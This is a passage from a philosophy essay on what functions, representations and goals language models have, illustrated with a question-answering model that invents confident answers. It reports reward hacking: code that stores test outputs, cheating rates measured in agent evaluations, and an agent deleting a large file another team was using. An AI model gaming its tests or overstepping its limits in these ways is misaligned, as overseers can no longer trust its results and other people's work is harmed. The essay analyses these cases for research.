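According to the abstract, a theory of functions in AI systems should set a standard that components can fail to meet, allow a component to misrepresent something, and be relevant to what researchers are trying to explain. Selected-effects functions also meet the first two requirements, so the case for deployment functions rests on relevance. Deployment functions may also deal with failure less well than they seem to. On this account, a component has a function because it contributes to the system's purpose, but a broken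 component contributes nothing. It is said to fail to make its "characteristic" contribution, which must mean what the component does on other occasions or in other copies. That works for an attention head that copies the country's name correctly for most questions and fails on one.

It works less well for a component that helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose the company gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for saying it doesn't know. Engineers test the model with and without the familiar-name feature, which also responds to obscure people with common names.

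| Questions | With the feature | Without the feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about famous subjects | 90 right, 10 wrong: +80 | 80 right, 5 wrong, 15 "don't know": +75 | +5 |
| 100 about obscure people with common names | 20 right, 80 wrong: −60 | 15 right, 25 wrong, 60 "don't know": −10 | −50 |

If a share q of users' questions concern obscure people, the feature's contribution per 100 questions is

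5(1 − q) − 50q = 5 − 55q

which is positive only when q is below 1/11, or about 9%. In a quiz app, where nearly all the questions are about famous subjects, the feature contributes to the service and so has a function. In a service for family historians it does not, although the weights are identical. A supporter could say that the feature's function is to signal well-known subjects in both services, and that it misfires on obscure people. But the family historians' service would be better without the feature, so it is unclear why its occasional help should determine its function there.

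On relevance, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* points to researchers who study the insides of models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They mostly want to know how a component affects the tasks people now use the model for, whatever role training gave it. This is a good argument about which answers count as failures. A family historian given a false birthplace for a great-grandfather doesn't care how the raters behaved. But a company that wants to prevent such answers needs to know that the raters rewarded guesses they hadn't checked. That history also helps to predict which questions will cause trouble. So relevance favours deployment functions for judging a model's answers, but much less clearly for explaining or correcting them.

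### Which models developers keep

Roman builders who kept a recipe because it worked were selecting among recipes, and AI developers select among models in a similar way. They choose the rewards, save copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training, test them, discard most of them, and build later models from the rest. If developers keep a model because it answers correctly, their aim becomes part of the model's selection history, and the selected-effects theory can cover it without a separate theory of artefacts.

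Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole trained models and their lineages as the things that evolve. On this view, gradient descent within one training run resembles the development of a single animal. A model has descendants when developers train it further, train a new model to imitate it, or reuse its training recipe with changes. Descendants resemble their parents, lineages differ, and developers are more likely to copy the successful ones. There are many rivals at this level, though they were hard to find inside a single network.

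In this scheme, a lineage of models can face two sets of tasks. Each model is trained to predict the next token, but developers choose which models to build on based on tests, deployment and users' preferences. Dalla Riva proves that a model can preserve every distinction that matters for predicting tokens and still miss one that matters for the tests. For example, whether a piece of code is correct may make little difference to the next token.

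An experiment by Dalla Riva shows how selection between models can affect what they learn. Very small language models were trained only on next-token prediction, using code in Lisp, a programming language full of brackets. Their training recipes differed in how much of the code kept its brackets. The test measured how much better a model predicted properly bracketed code than the same code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was about zero for a model trained without brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of the code had them and 0.78 when all of it did. Dalla Riva then let models with better test results become parents more often. Over 25 generations, this changed what later models trained on, raising the average share of code with brackets from 0.47 to 0.89, even though no model trained on the test itself.

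Which parts of a model or its training recipe have a function depends partly on what is passed from one model to the next. When a company trains its next model from random weights, the new model's components inherit nothing from the old one. But parts of the recipe, such as the choice of text or the instructions to raters, may be kept because earlier models did well with them, and those parts can then have the function of producing accurate models. If the company instead continues training an old checkpoint, it passes on the weights themselves, and a component can be present because of both gradient descent and the developers' choice.

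Dalla Riva cautions that the assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than the commercial market, where the tasks that decide success may change quickly. It is also unclear what developers select for, since fitness in this scheme is performance on tests and not the developers' satisfaction. Suppose they compare two checkpoints on 100 questions about famous subjects. Checkpoint A gets 92 right and checkpoint B gets 90, so they keep A. On 100 questions about obscure people, which the test omits, A would have invented 60 answers and B only 20. B serves the designers' aim better, but by Sober's test the developers selected for the score, because they would have kept A however many answers it invented about obscure people and would have dropped any model with a lower score.

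Like Fodor's human breeder, the developers can think about correctness separately from the score, and they may sincerely say that they kept A because it answers correctly. But their choice between A and B depended on correctness only as far as the test measured it. Their aim affects the history only if it leads someone to change a test, a reward or a decision. It had an influence earlier, when they decided what to test, and it may have more later. If users complain and the developers add questions about obscure people, inventing birthplaces will start to lower a checkpoint's score, and the developers will keep models like B.

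Selecting a model by its test score advances the designers' aim more when scores correlate strongly with real usefulness. Suppose scores and usefulness are jointly normally distributed with correlation ρ, and the designers keep the best-scoring of ten checkpoints. On average, the chosen checkpoint is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in score and 1.54ρ in usefulness. The gain in usefulness is therefore about 1.23 standard deviations if ρ is 0.8, but only 0.31 if ρ is 0.2.

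Even a large rise in usefulness doesn't establish selection for usefulness, since usefulness could merely accompany the score, as greenness accompanied smallness in Sober's toy. Whether there was selection for usefulness depends on what causes the correlation. If the test compares answers with a reliable list of correct ones, correct answers raise the score because they are correct. The developers then select for correctness as well as for the score, at least on the subjects the list covers.

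### A false birthplace under each account

Suppose a user asks where an obscure chemist was born, and the model confidently names the wrong town. The answer is plausible enough that a rater would have believed it.

| Source of the function | What the model is for | The false birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' intention | Giving correct answers | Failure |
| Use by a family historian | Finding out about real people | Failure |
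| Use by a novelist inventing a character's background | Supplying plausible details | Success |
| Selection by a test that checks obscure facts against records | Giving correct answers | Failure |
| Selection by raters who don't check | Giving answers that raters accept | Success |

The designers' intentions give the most consistent verdict on the answer, but they explain very little about why the model gave it. Suppose two companies both want a model that answers correctly, and one trains its model on unchecked scores while the other uses a reliable list. Both models would be for giving correct answers. Their different histories of selection could explain why only one habitually invented birthplaces, but their shared function could not. However, if training and testing only ever selected for unchecked approval, that history gives no reason to regard the answer as a failure, and the designers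 need to appeal to what they wanted.

A person judging a model cares whether it suits their own use, and the answer varies from person to person. The same model can work for a novelist and fail a family historian without any part of it being broken.

### When makers, deployers and users disagree

*Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* (Koslicki, 2023) describes a family of theories on which an artefact is whatever its original authors (its designers, inventors, builders and producers) intended it to be. On a strict version, a lighthouse that has been a hotel for fifty years is still a lighthouse. In Wheeler's bank example, everyone involved shared one intention, but a language model has many authors, who may want different things from it. The researchers might want accurate answers while the sales team wants answers that keep people subscribed. If they agreed only on building a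 helpful assistant, their shared intention may be too vague to settle whether the model should guess.

Deployment functions raise the opposite difficulty, because designing, deploying and using a system can each give it one. Suppose a company makes a general-purpose model, a law firm deploys it to summarise contracts, and one of the firm's clerks uses it to write limericks. The model then has three functions, and it would gain a fourth if someone used it to write fraudulent emails. This seems like too many, since chairs aren't for standing on even though people often stand on them to change light bulbs.

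The clerk's limericks don't give the model a new function by the standard that Grzankowski and colleagues applied to WD-40, since nobody will develop the model differently because of them. The law firm's case is less clear because the firm may not have changed any weights, but it did make a service by combining the model with its own instructions and documents. It therefore makes sense to take the model's function from the company that developed it, the service's function from the firm that assembled it, and the purpose of a single conversation from the user.

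Much of the apparent disagreement about what a model is for arises because people are talking about different purposes. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent email defeats the user's purpose in that conversation, but may still do exactly what its developers made it to do. A disagreement remains when two parties can both claim to have made the model, as the researchers and the sales team can. There may be no fact about which of them is right, unless the decisions about what to reward and which checkpoints to keep favoured one side.

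### Whether a borrowed function could be the model's own

A function that comes from use lasts only as long as the use. If a company started running its question-answering model as a generator of fictional biographies, the model would have a new deployment function even though its weights hadn't changed. The designers' original intention can't change in this way, because it is in the past, but it is still a fact about the designers rather than the model. Similarly, a thermostat is for keeping a room warm because its designers intended that, but few people would call this the thermostat's own purpose.

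A function that a thing inherits is no less its own. The honeybee's dance gets its function from the mechanism that produced it, and the dance really is for sending bees to nectar. But the dance and the mechanism are both part of the life of the bee, while the model inherits its function from people, whose intentions have a history quite separate from the model's.

Wheeler imagines a duplicate of a language model that came into existence by accident, without training on anything people wrote, and holds that the duplicate's sentences would not be true. It would have no artefact function, because nobody made it for a purpose, and no selected-effects function, because nothing selected its weights. But it would gain a deployment function as soon as someone found it and asked it questions. Since anyone can so quickly give a deployment function to something with no relevant history, there is only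 weak reason to count that function as the model's own.

Selection by people has a better claim to determine function. Farmers bred sheepdogs to gather sheep, so the breed's tendency to do so began with human purposes. But if a farmer sells the flock, the dog's tendency keeps its function, because the function depends on why dogs of that kind have the tendency. Similarly, if weights persisted because they produced correct answers, that remains their function even after the company changes its mind. The designers' aim helped to start the selection process, but the function now depends on what that process did to the model. A sheepdog usually also wants to gather sheep, but the fact that farmers successfully bred for the behaviour doesn't by itself show this.

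## Assigning several functions, or leaving the question open

Neander's rule, Millikan's theory and the designers' intentions can each give the question-answering model a different function. More than one of these functions may be correct, or there may be no fact about which one is. Something inside the system could also determine which is correct.

### A description for each question

Goode and Griffiths, who warned against using Sober's test on chains of effects, argue that philosophers often treat complementary descriptions of a function as if only one could be true. Biologists can describe one process of selection at several levels, and true descriptions at different levels don't conflict.

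For the question-answering model, each description explains something different. Any explanation of why one weight in the familiar-name feature is 0.8 rather than 0.5 has to mention the loss and the raters' scores, because each update moved the weight in whichever direction would improve them. Training kept the whole feature because it signals common names, and later layers used this signal to produce flat answers, which fitted the pretraining text and later pleased raters. The company released the model because it gave mostly correct answers in the company's tests. Nobody could work out the weight's value from those test results, or the reason for the release from the gradient.

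These questions are about different things, namely a weight, a component and a whole model, so their answers could hardly conflict. Pluralism matters more when several descriptions apply to the same item. The familiar-name feature signals common names, leads to flat answers and helps the model score well. Training favoured it for all three effects, and on Goode and Griffiths' view all three descriptions of its function can be true. But not every effect is a function, since the brevity of flat answers is still a by-product.

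The drawback appears when a user asks about the invented chemist with a common name and the model makes up a birthplace. The feature signalled a common name and led to an unhedged answer, but a rater who checked the answer would have given it a low score. So the feature performed two of its functions and failed at the third. This is consistent, since a heart can pump well without keeping a poisoned animal alive. But anyone who asks whether the feature went wrong still has to say which function they mean.

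### Joining the descriptions together

Nicholas Agar's 1993 proposal avoids such split verdicts by combining the candidates in one description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Agar holds that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food, because all of these properties helped cause the selection. A frog that snaps at a pellet is then wrong, since a pellet isn't food. Similarly, the familiar-name feature would represent a common name followed by a flat statement, and its activity would be a mistake if the name weren't common or no flat statement followed.

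Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, objects that the list of properties grows too long. Dragonflies have nerve cells that respond to small moving targets and steer the insect towards them. If these cells represented every property that mattered to selection, they would represent something like a small, black, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito. No scientist describes the cells that way. Artiga also repeats Neander's joke that a theory could also avoid indeterminacy by claiming that every mental state represents that today is Tuesday.

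A supporter of Agar could keep the list short, but would then need a rule for where to end it. A joint description is also less useful to researchers than its separate parts, because only the part about the name helps them predict what will activate the familiar-name feature.

### What keeps the properties together

Martínez looks instead for whatever makes the properties occur together. In the earlier example, the creature Democritus has a mechanism that switches on near orange, round things, most of which are peaches. The mechanism could evolve only because something in the environment kept linking a property that Democritus can detect with one that is good for it. Martínez uses this link to find the content:

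1. Start with properties that explain why selection favoured the mechanism, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
2. Find the process that keeps producing these properties together, which here is the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that the same process keeps with them, such as having a certain DNA.

The result is a cluster of properties that English speakers call a peach, so the mechanism's activity represents a peach. If a cardboard orange sets off that activity in Democritus, the activity is a mistake. It doesn't matter much which property the procedure starts with, because being round and being unpoisoned both lead to the same process and so to the same cluster. The properties must not occur together just by chance.

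More than one process can qualify at the second step, because large processes contain smaller ones. If the whole Earth regulated itself like an organism, that process would keep peaches orange and nutritious, but it would also maintain the Earth's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised process, the one that keeps the fewest other properties together.

Artiga accepts the general idea but objects that the procedure can't exclude the light patterns on a dragonfly's retina, which also regularly accompany mosquitoes, and that some things animals represent, such as redness, may not be clusters. In a revised version, Artiga starts with the properties that explain the success of a signal's consumer, as Millikan's theory does, and picks the one that best explains why the others occur with it. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, nutritious and able to fly, but being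 small doesn't explain why it is nutritious. So if dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, their nerve cells would represent mosquitoes. Honeybees collect water to cool their nests, and their signals represent water because being water explains why the substance is liquid and cools the nest as it evaporates.

Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers. Being a mosquito doesn't explain the presence of an aphid, so Artiga accepts that the signal represents a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper, and so on. When none of the properties explains any other, the procedure can't narrow the list, and the content includes all of them, which is close to Agar's answer.

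For the question-answering model, "correct" and "confident" do seem to have a common cause when the subject is familiar. If many people write about a subject, its name is common, writers state facts about it without hedging, and the model learns more of those facts. Being widely discussed could then be the common cause for the familiar-name feature, as being a peach is for Democritus. On Martínez's proposal, the feature would represent that a subject is widely discussed, and its response to the invented chemist would be a mistake, like Democritus's response to the cardboard orange. Artiga's version is less likely to give this result, because it considers only properties that explain the later layers' success, and in pretraining that success required only that a flat continuation came next.

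On obscure subjects, the link between confidence and correctness may come entirely from the raters. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and half are correct. Half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones sound confident. If the raters approve only the 25 that are both correct and confident, every approved answer has both properties, even though confident answers were no more likely than hedged ones to be correct. If the raters ignored confidence, they would approve all 50 correct answers, and only half of those would sound confident.

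The raters' habits could also be seen as a process that keeps the properties together. By rewarding answers that have both, raters make the model produce more such answers, much as one peach leads to others. This is a fair use of Martínez's procedure, but the third step then brings in everything else the raters like, including politeness and plausible detail. The natural name for that cluster is "answers that these raters approve of" rather than "correct answers", especially where raters seldom check. Martínez's approach can therefore be used to distinguish two cases with similar scores, but this requires evidence about what links the properties before anyone awards a score.

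### Accepting that there is no single answer

Other philosophers doubt that the frog's signal has one definite content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Daniel Dennett held in 1995 that this sort of indeterminacy is harmless. In *Internal perspectivalism*, Winning (2020) agrees, drawing on Dennett to argue that a frog has only one category for the things it snaps at and cannot sort flies from other small dark things. The choice between "fly" and "small dark thing" arises only when people translate that category into a human language, which has words for both.

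David Papineau argued in 1998 that a creature's mental states have definite contents only if it has beliefs and desires that work together. A belief's content is then the condition that ensures the actions it leads to will satisfy the desires behind them. A frog has no such system, so on this view nothing gives its signal a definite content. Papineau gave up this restriction in 2016 and now thinks simpler creatures can have states with definite contents too.

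Bergman also develops an argument that appeared in an early form in Papineau's paper. Philosophers disagree about which theory of content is right, and about what the right theory should say about the frog. Some favour food as the content because it makes sense of the frog's behaviour. Others favour small dark things because they want the content to reflect what the frog can tell apart. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this deadlock is that there is no single right answer. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for that, since philosophers also disagree on questions that do have answers. The argument is stronger here because both sides accept the same facts about frogs and their history, and differ only over which of those facts to call the content.

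Bergman compares this indeterminacy with vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet "bald" is a useful word, and it plainly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a far worse kind of indeterminacy. If only past uses fixed a word's meaning, any future use would fit some rule that also fits the past ones, just as some curve passes through any set of points. The frog's signal is more like "bald", because the candidates for its content form a short, orderly list. A frog that could talk would still benefit from hearing a sentence that could mean either "there's a fly over there" or "there's a small dark thing over there".

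Bergman admits that the comparison is imperfect. Some people are clearly bald, but there may be no case in which everyone agrees that a signal is true. Bergman also suggests that an indeterminate signal has several contents at once, each with its own use in explanation. This brings the view close to Goode and Griffiths' pluralism.

Bergman argues that human beliefs have more definite contents because people arrive at them in many ways and use them for many purposes. A frog might learn to ignore small dark things after the pop of an airgun. If its signal meant "small dark thing", the frog would now be missing things it ought to report, even though it had become better at finding food. It is more natural to say that the signal was about food all along. A belief also has no single behaviour tied to it, so its content has to be a condition that helps whatever the person uses it for. Artiga worries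 that accepting indeterminate contents in dragonflies would still mean accepting them in many unconscious states of the human brain, which cognitive scientists usually treat as having definite contents.

A language model probably contains states of both kinds. The familiar-name feature has a narrow range of inputs and one main effect, so it is like the frog's signal. A record of Australia's capital that helps predict many kinds of text is more like a belief. Bergman's argument gives that record a more definite content, but doesn't show whether the record is about the capital or about the city that writers take to be the capital.

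The indeterminacy is mild for models if the same outputs usually count as errors under each candidate function. In the earlier example, the habit of answering flatly produced 100 answers about familiar names and 100 about obscure ones, and raters accepted every wrong answer they didn't check. The habit's function could be to give correct answers or to give answers that raters accept, and those unchecked wrong answers are errors only under the first.

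| Flat answers | Failures if the habit is for correct answers | Failures if it is for accepted answers | Answers in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about familiar names | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 about obscure names | 80 | 10 | 70 |

The list of candidates is short in both rows, as Bergman's comparison requires, so the indeterminacy is bounded in each. It is mild only for familiar names, where the disputed answers are a minority, somewhat like borderline cases of baldness. Most answers about obscure names are disputed, and these are the confident falsehoods that people most want a theory of function to classify. A word that left 70 cases in 100 undecided would be of little use for sorting them.

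### Standards that a system enforces on itself

Winning thinks that accepting indeterminacy gives up too soon, and illustrates the problem with mice. Suppose some mice have hearing that has become especially sensitive to one band of frequencies, because the hawks that hunt them make noise in it. Hearing anything else has hardly ever helped these mice. Then a mutation makes some of the hawks almost silent in that band, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks, or predators, but not if its function is to detect noisy hawks, or sounds in general. The history of selection fits all four descriptions. They differ in how general they are and don't form a chain of effects, so preferring the nearest effect doesn't help us choose between them.

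Winning thinks that what counts as malfunction has to be determined by something that treats different cases as the same. Natural selection doesn't sort cases into types, since animals succeed or fail with the traits they have. But some parts of organisms do. An enzyme binds to one kind of molecule despite small differences between molecules of that kind. Some proteins also monitor other parts of the cell. When too many proteins in a cell have folded into the wrong shape, sensor proteins can make the cell slow down production, make more of the molecules that help with folding, or destroy itself. On Winning's view, the cell thereby enforces a standard for its own parts, which determines what counts as malfunction.

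A factory run entirely by robots works in the same way. Some robots build things, and others patrol the factory and send faulty builders for repair. Whatever the patrolling robots treat as a fault is a fault by the factory's own standard, even if a visitor would have chosen a different one. This account doesn't depend on the robots' history, so it is a rival to the selected-effects theory. No such monitor checks the heart as a whole, but Winning argues that many molecular monitors together set a standard for it, though nobody knows in detail how.

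Winning adds that simple feedback isn't enough. A thermostat reacts to any departure from the set temperature, but nothing in it determines how large a departure counts as a malfunction. This rules out the loss, which corrects every error in proportion to its size. The baseline in reinforcement learning comes closer, because training strengthens answers that score above the average and weakens the rest. But the average rises as the model improves, so an answer that scores 6 may count as good early in training and bad later. An automatic pass/fail test of a program does apply a fixed standard.

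All of these belong to the training program, though, and most stop running before anyone uses the model. A deployed service might have a separate filter that blocks some answers and sends them back for another attempt, but the filter would set a standard for the service as a whole. For the model to have its own standard, some part of the network would have to sort draft answers into acceptable and unacceptable ones and reliably trigger a rewrite of the unacceptable ones. A model that rereads its drafts before replying might contain such a part. Researchers could look for it by suppressing candidate components and checking whether the rewriting stops.

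Even then, the standard might not be one the designers would recognise. If the checking part passes any draft that sounds plausible, a plausible falsehood meets the model's own standard. If that part breaks and passes everything, no draft counts as wrong by that standard, unless something else monitors the checker. The standard can also be hard to describe. Winning considers an enzyme that might be detecting either a harmful by-product or the faulty reaction that produced it, and replies that the enzyme's category is definite even if no human word matches it. This is reasonable for enzymes, but a company that wants to know whether its model is for giving correct answers needs the standard in words.

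### When a decision forces a choice

Naming several functions does no harm when they all lead to the same decision. Suppose a company will release a service only if it fails on at most a quarter of questions. For familiar names, the service fails on 20% of questions if its function is to give correct answers, and on 5% if its function is to give answers that raters accept. The company would release it in either case, so it can leave the question of function open. For obscure names, the rates are 80% and 10%, so the company has to choose between the two functions before it can decide whether to release the service.

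A practical rule is to state the decision first, work out what each candidate function would imply for it, and choose between the functions only if the implications differ. The choice should then depend on the question behind the decision, as Goode and Griffiths' view suggests. An engineer looking for a broken component needs to know its most immediate function. Someone redesigning the rewards needs to know what the raters' scores selected for. The decision to release the service depends on what users need from it, so the standard is correct answers, even if training never selected for them on obscure subjects. The company should then say that this standard comes from its own aims or its users' needs, not from what the model was selected to do.

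The company should also choose its standard before it looks at the answers. Winning borrows a warning from a debate about justified belief, where critics complain that a philosopher can start with the verdict that seems right and then pick whichever description supports it. The company could do the same by judging its model on correctness for familiar names and on acceptance for obscure ones. It would then report failure rates of 20% for the familiar names and 10% for the obscure ones, and the service would seem to work better on the obscure names, even though the model has less information about them.

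## Moving from a model's function to its purposes

A company that judges its model by whether the answers are correct can tell when the model fails, but it doesn't yet know what the model is trying to do. A model whose function is to answer questions isn't necessarily trying to answer them, because trying takes more than having a function. What people say about a model's aims also depends on which function they start from, and the possible functions lead to different judgments of the same output.

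### Four outputs and four functions

The question-answering model might produce these outputs at different stages of its training:

- A likely but false continuation. The text is a forum post of the kind in which 60% of writers name Sydney as Australia's capital. The pretrained model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, and the post does continue with "Sydney".
- A correct, blunt answer. A user insists that the capital is Sydney, and the model replies, "No, you're wrong. It's Canberra." The rater finds this rude and gives it 3, when the average score is 5.
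- A confident false answer. The model names the wrong town as an obscure chemist's birthplace. The rater doesn't look it up and gives the answer 8.
- Code written only to pass the tests. The task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the model's program just stores the right outputs for the three lists in the tests. It passes and earns the full reward.

The verdicts below are about the whole model, so "malfunction" doesn't imply that a component is broken. In reinforcement learning, the loss is in effect the negative of the average score, so an output that scores above average counts as a success at lowering the loss. The rewarded feature is common usage in the forum post example, confidence in the example with two answers, and passing the tests in the code example.

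| Output | Lowering the loss | Predicting the next token | Tracking the rewarded feature | Serving the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" in a forum post | Success | Success | Success | Malfunction |
| "No, you're wrong. It's Canberra." | Malfunction | Success | Success | Success |
| The false birthplace | Success | Malfunction | Success | Malfunction |
| Code that stores three outputs | Success | Malfunction | Success | Malfunction |

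The model's loss on the forum post is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have at most 0.01 left for "Sydney", so its loss would be at least 4.6. Predicting the falsehood therefore fits three of the descriptions and conflicts only with the designers' aim of correct answers. Even the designers might not mind at this stage, since they need an accurate predictor before post-training starts.

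The blunt answer scored 2 below the average, so training will make it less likely. If the model is for lowering the loss, the answer is a malfunction. But it fits the text, because people on forums often contradict each other in such words. It is also correct, as the designers wanted, and as confident as an answer can be. The raters usually reward confidence, but this time the rudeness mattered more. Training can select for a feature even if that feature sometimes lowers the model's score.

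The false birthplace scored 3 above the average because it sounded sure, but it does not serve the designers, because it is false. Training a model to sound sure can also make it a worse predictor. If biographies of such chemists name 20 towns equally often, a good predictor gives each town a probability of 0.05, for an average loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. If post-training has led the model to give one town 0.9 and divide the rest equally among the other 19, its average loss on those biographies rises to about 5.0.

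The sorting program passed, so it counts as a success by both the loss and the rewarded feature. Programmers who want to sort lists hardly ever write a program that returns three stored outputs, so a model that matched ordinary code would rarely write one either. The program is also useless to anyone who needs to sort a different list.

All four outputs track the rewarded feature. If tracking it is the model's function, the model isn't faulty in any of these cases, and the designers' choice of rewards is to blame.

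### How often agents cheat

The sorting program is an invented example, but similar behavior is common enough to measure in agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by running programs and editing files. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. By this definition, a reward hack tracks the rewarded feature but fails to serve the designers.

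The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For the tracker, researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines some of these results with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
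| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the top models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

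In these rates, Gray Swan counts writing code that games its tests, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These runs count as cheating by the designers' standard, so the rates show how often that standard and the checks give different results, not what training selected for. One model might cheat in half its runs because its training tasks had weak tests and cheating earned reward. Another might cheat just as often because training rewarded persistence in honest work, and persistence leads to cheating when a task is very hard. By Sober's test, training selected for cheating only in the first model.

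Training seems to matter a great deal. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat at cybersecurity tasks in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. According to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the institute attributes the cheating largely to particular training techniques and not to capability alone.

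### Why a heart has no goals

A heart is for pumping blood, and it can do so well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. Similarly, if an agent cheats in most of its runs, its having the function of passing the tests isn't enough to show that it is trying to pass them.

Butlin places hearts between glaciers and agents. A glacier affects its surroundings, but its activity has no standard to meet. A heart's activity has a standard that comes from its function, while an agent's has one that comes from a goal. The question is what kind of history produces goals as well as functions.

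Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action. For example, a bird pecks at pellets and finds the red ones tasty. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and because of this correlation, the state comes to cause pecking through learning. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action. The theory sensibly excludes thermostats, whose internal state tracks temperature but did not come to control the heating through learning.

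However, it includes AlexNet, the image-sorting network, because AlexNet learned to produce the label "panda" from an internal pattern that correlates with pandas. Yet it isn't natural to say that AlexNet pursues anything by classifying images, any more than the heart does by pumping.

Butlin compares AlexNet with DQN, a network from the same period that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, and it output joystick moves. AlexNet's training program supplied the correct label for every picture, but nobody told DQN which move was correct. DQN's moves also changed what appeared on the screen, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

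A move may therefore earn nothing and still be the best one, because it leads somewhere valuable. DQN learned such moves by estimating, for each situation s and move a, the total future score Q(s, a), in which later points count for slightly less. After each move, the training program changed the estimate in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the change in the score, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best move there according to the current estimates, and γ is the discount on later points.

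Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or go through a door for no points and then open a chest worth 10, which also ends the round. γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each update changes an estimate by half the amount the formula gives. The first time the player opens the chest, the chest's estimate rises to 5 and the door's stays at zero. The second time, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for the door, so the door's estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so a player that picks the action with the highest estimate will now choose the door. With more practice, the door's estimate approaches 9.

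Going through the door has become a habit because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental value and defines an agent as a system that meets two conditions:

1. It produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. Information about how its outputs change its later inputs influences that process, and the process works to increase a certain kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

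All agents in this sense have goals, and nothing else does. A part of a system can have a function but not a goal, because only the whole system interacts with its surroundings over an episode.

Some borderline cases clarify the definition of an agent. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally isn't an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change what it faces next. A program that plans a route on a map its programmers supplied isn't one either, because it hasn't learned anything. A trained network with frozen weights is still an agent, because its moves result from the kind of learning the definition requires. If engineers train a second network to copy DQN's moves by showing it the correct move for each screen, the copy isn't an agent, even if it plays just as well.

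This last verdict is the hardest to accept. Butlin argues that instrumental value affected only the data the copy learned from, while the copy's own training treated each screen separately. Anyone who accepts that history determines function has some reason to accept this. But it means that two networks with identical behaviour can differ in whether they have goals, so goals in Butlin's sense are a poor guide to what a network will do next.

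### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Butlin denies that language models trained only on prediction have goals. Pretraining never rewarded such a model for choosing tokens with later ones in mind, though this might seem useful when the model writes a long passage and each token it produces becomes part of its next input. During pretraining, the model's predictions never changed the text.

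Some translation programs use beam search, which compares several whole sentences before printing one. Butlin doesn't count this kind of looking ahead as agency, because the program's outputs are whole sentences and nothing selects them for their effects on later inputs.

Butlin's 2022 paper mentions language models with additional reinforcement learning but does not assess their goals separately. The definition gives a fairly clear answer for agents that work in many steps. A coding agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. Its edits determine what it reads next, and it receives the reward at the end. If training strengthens early edits because they lead to later success, the agent has a goal in Butlin's sense.

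The question-answering model is harder to classify because its post-training consists of single answers to unrelated questions. If the whole answer counts as one output, the model is like the program at the slot machines, since its answer doesn't affect the next question. If each token counts as an output, each one changes the model's next input, and the score comes at the end of an episode.

Counting tokens is more reasonable, because the model can't take a token back. A program that uses beam search compares complete sentences before choosing one, but the question-answering model has to continue from each token it writes. Suppose it answers a long sum by writing out the steps half the time and by stating a total straight away the other half, and a correct total scores 1. It is right 90% of the time with the steps and 60% without them. The average score is 0.75, so openings that lead into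 the steps score 0.15 above it on average, and the others score 0.15 below. The first word of the working scores nothing by itself, but training strengthens it because it makes a correct total more likely.

Many current language models therefore probably have goals in Butlin's sense, and they keep these goals after training stops. Models trained only to imitate another model's answers would not have such goals, however similar their answers were.

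On this account, the goal is greater reward, because that is the feedback the training process increased. Butlin says the account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. A model could write out its working from pure habit, with nothing inside it that represents a score. Its outputs would still have reward as their goal, in the sense that reward is the standard for assessing them. Deciding whether the model also wants reward requires a theory of desire.

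### What a desire is selected to produce

On a selected-effects theory of desire, what someone wants also depends on history. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, holds that a desire is for the effect it has the biological purpose of producing. This is the effect that led some past process to select the ability to form that desire. The process can be evolution or learning. For example, when a pigeon learns to press a bar to get food, that learning can give a desire its content.

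History is used to distinguish the object of a desire from the desire's other results. A desire for chocolate leads to eating chocolate, but also to weight gain and an empty wrapper. If every result counted as the object, the desire would be for all three.

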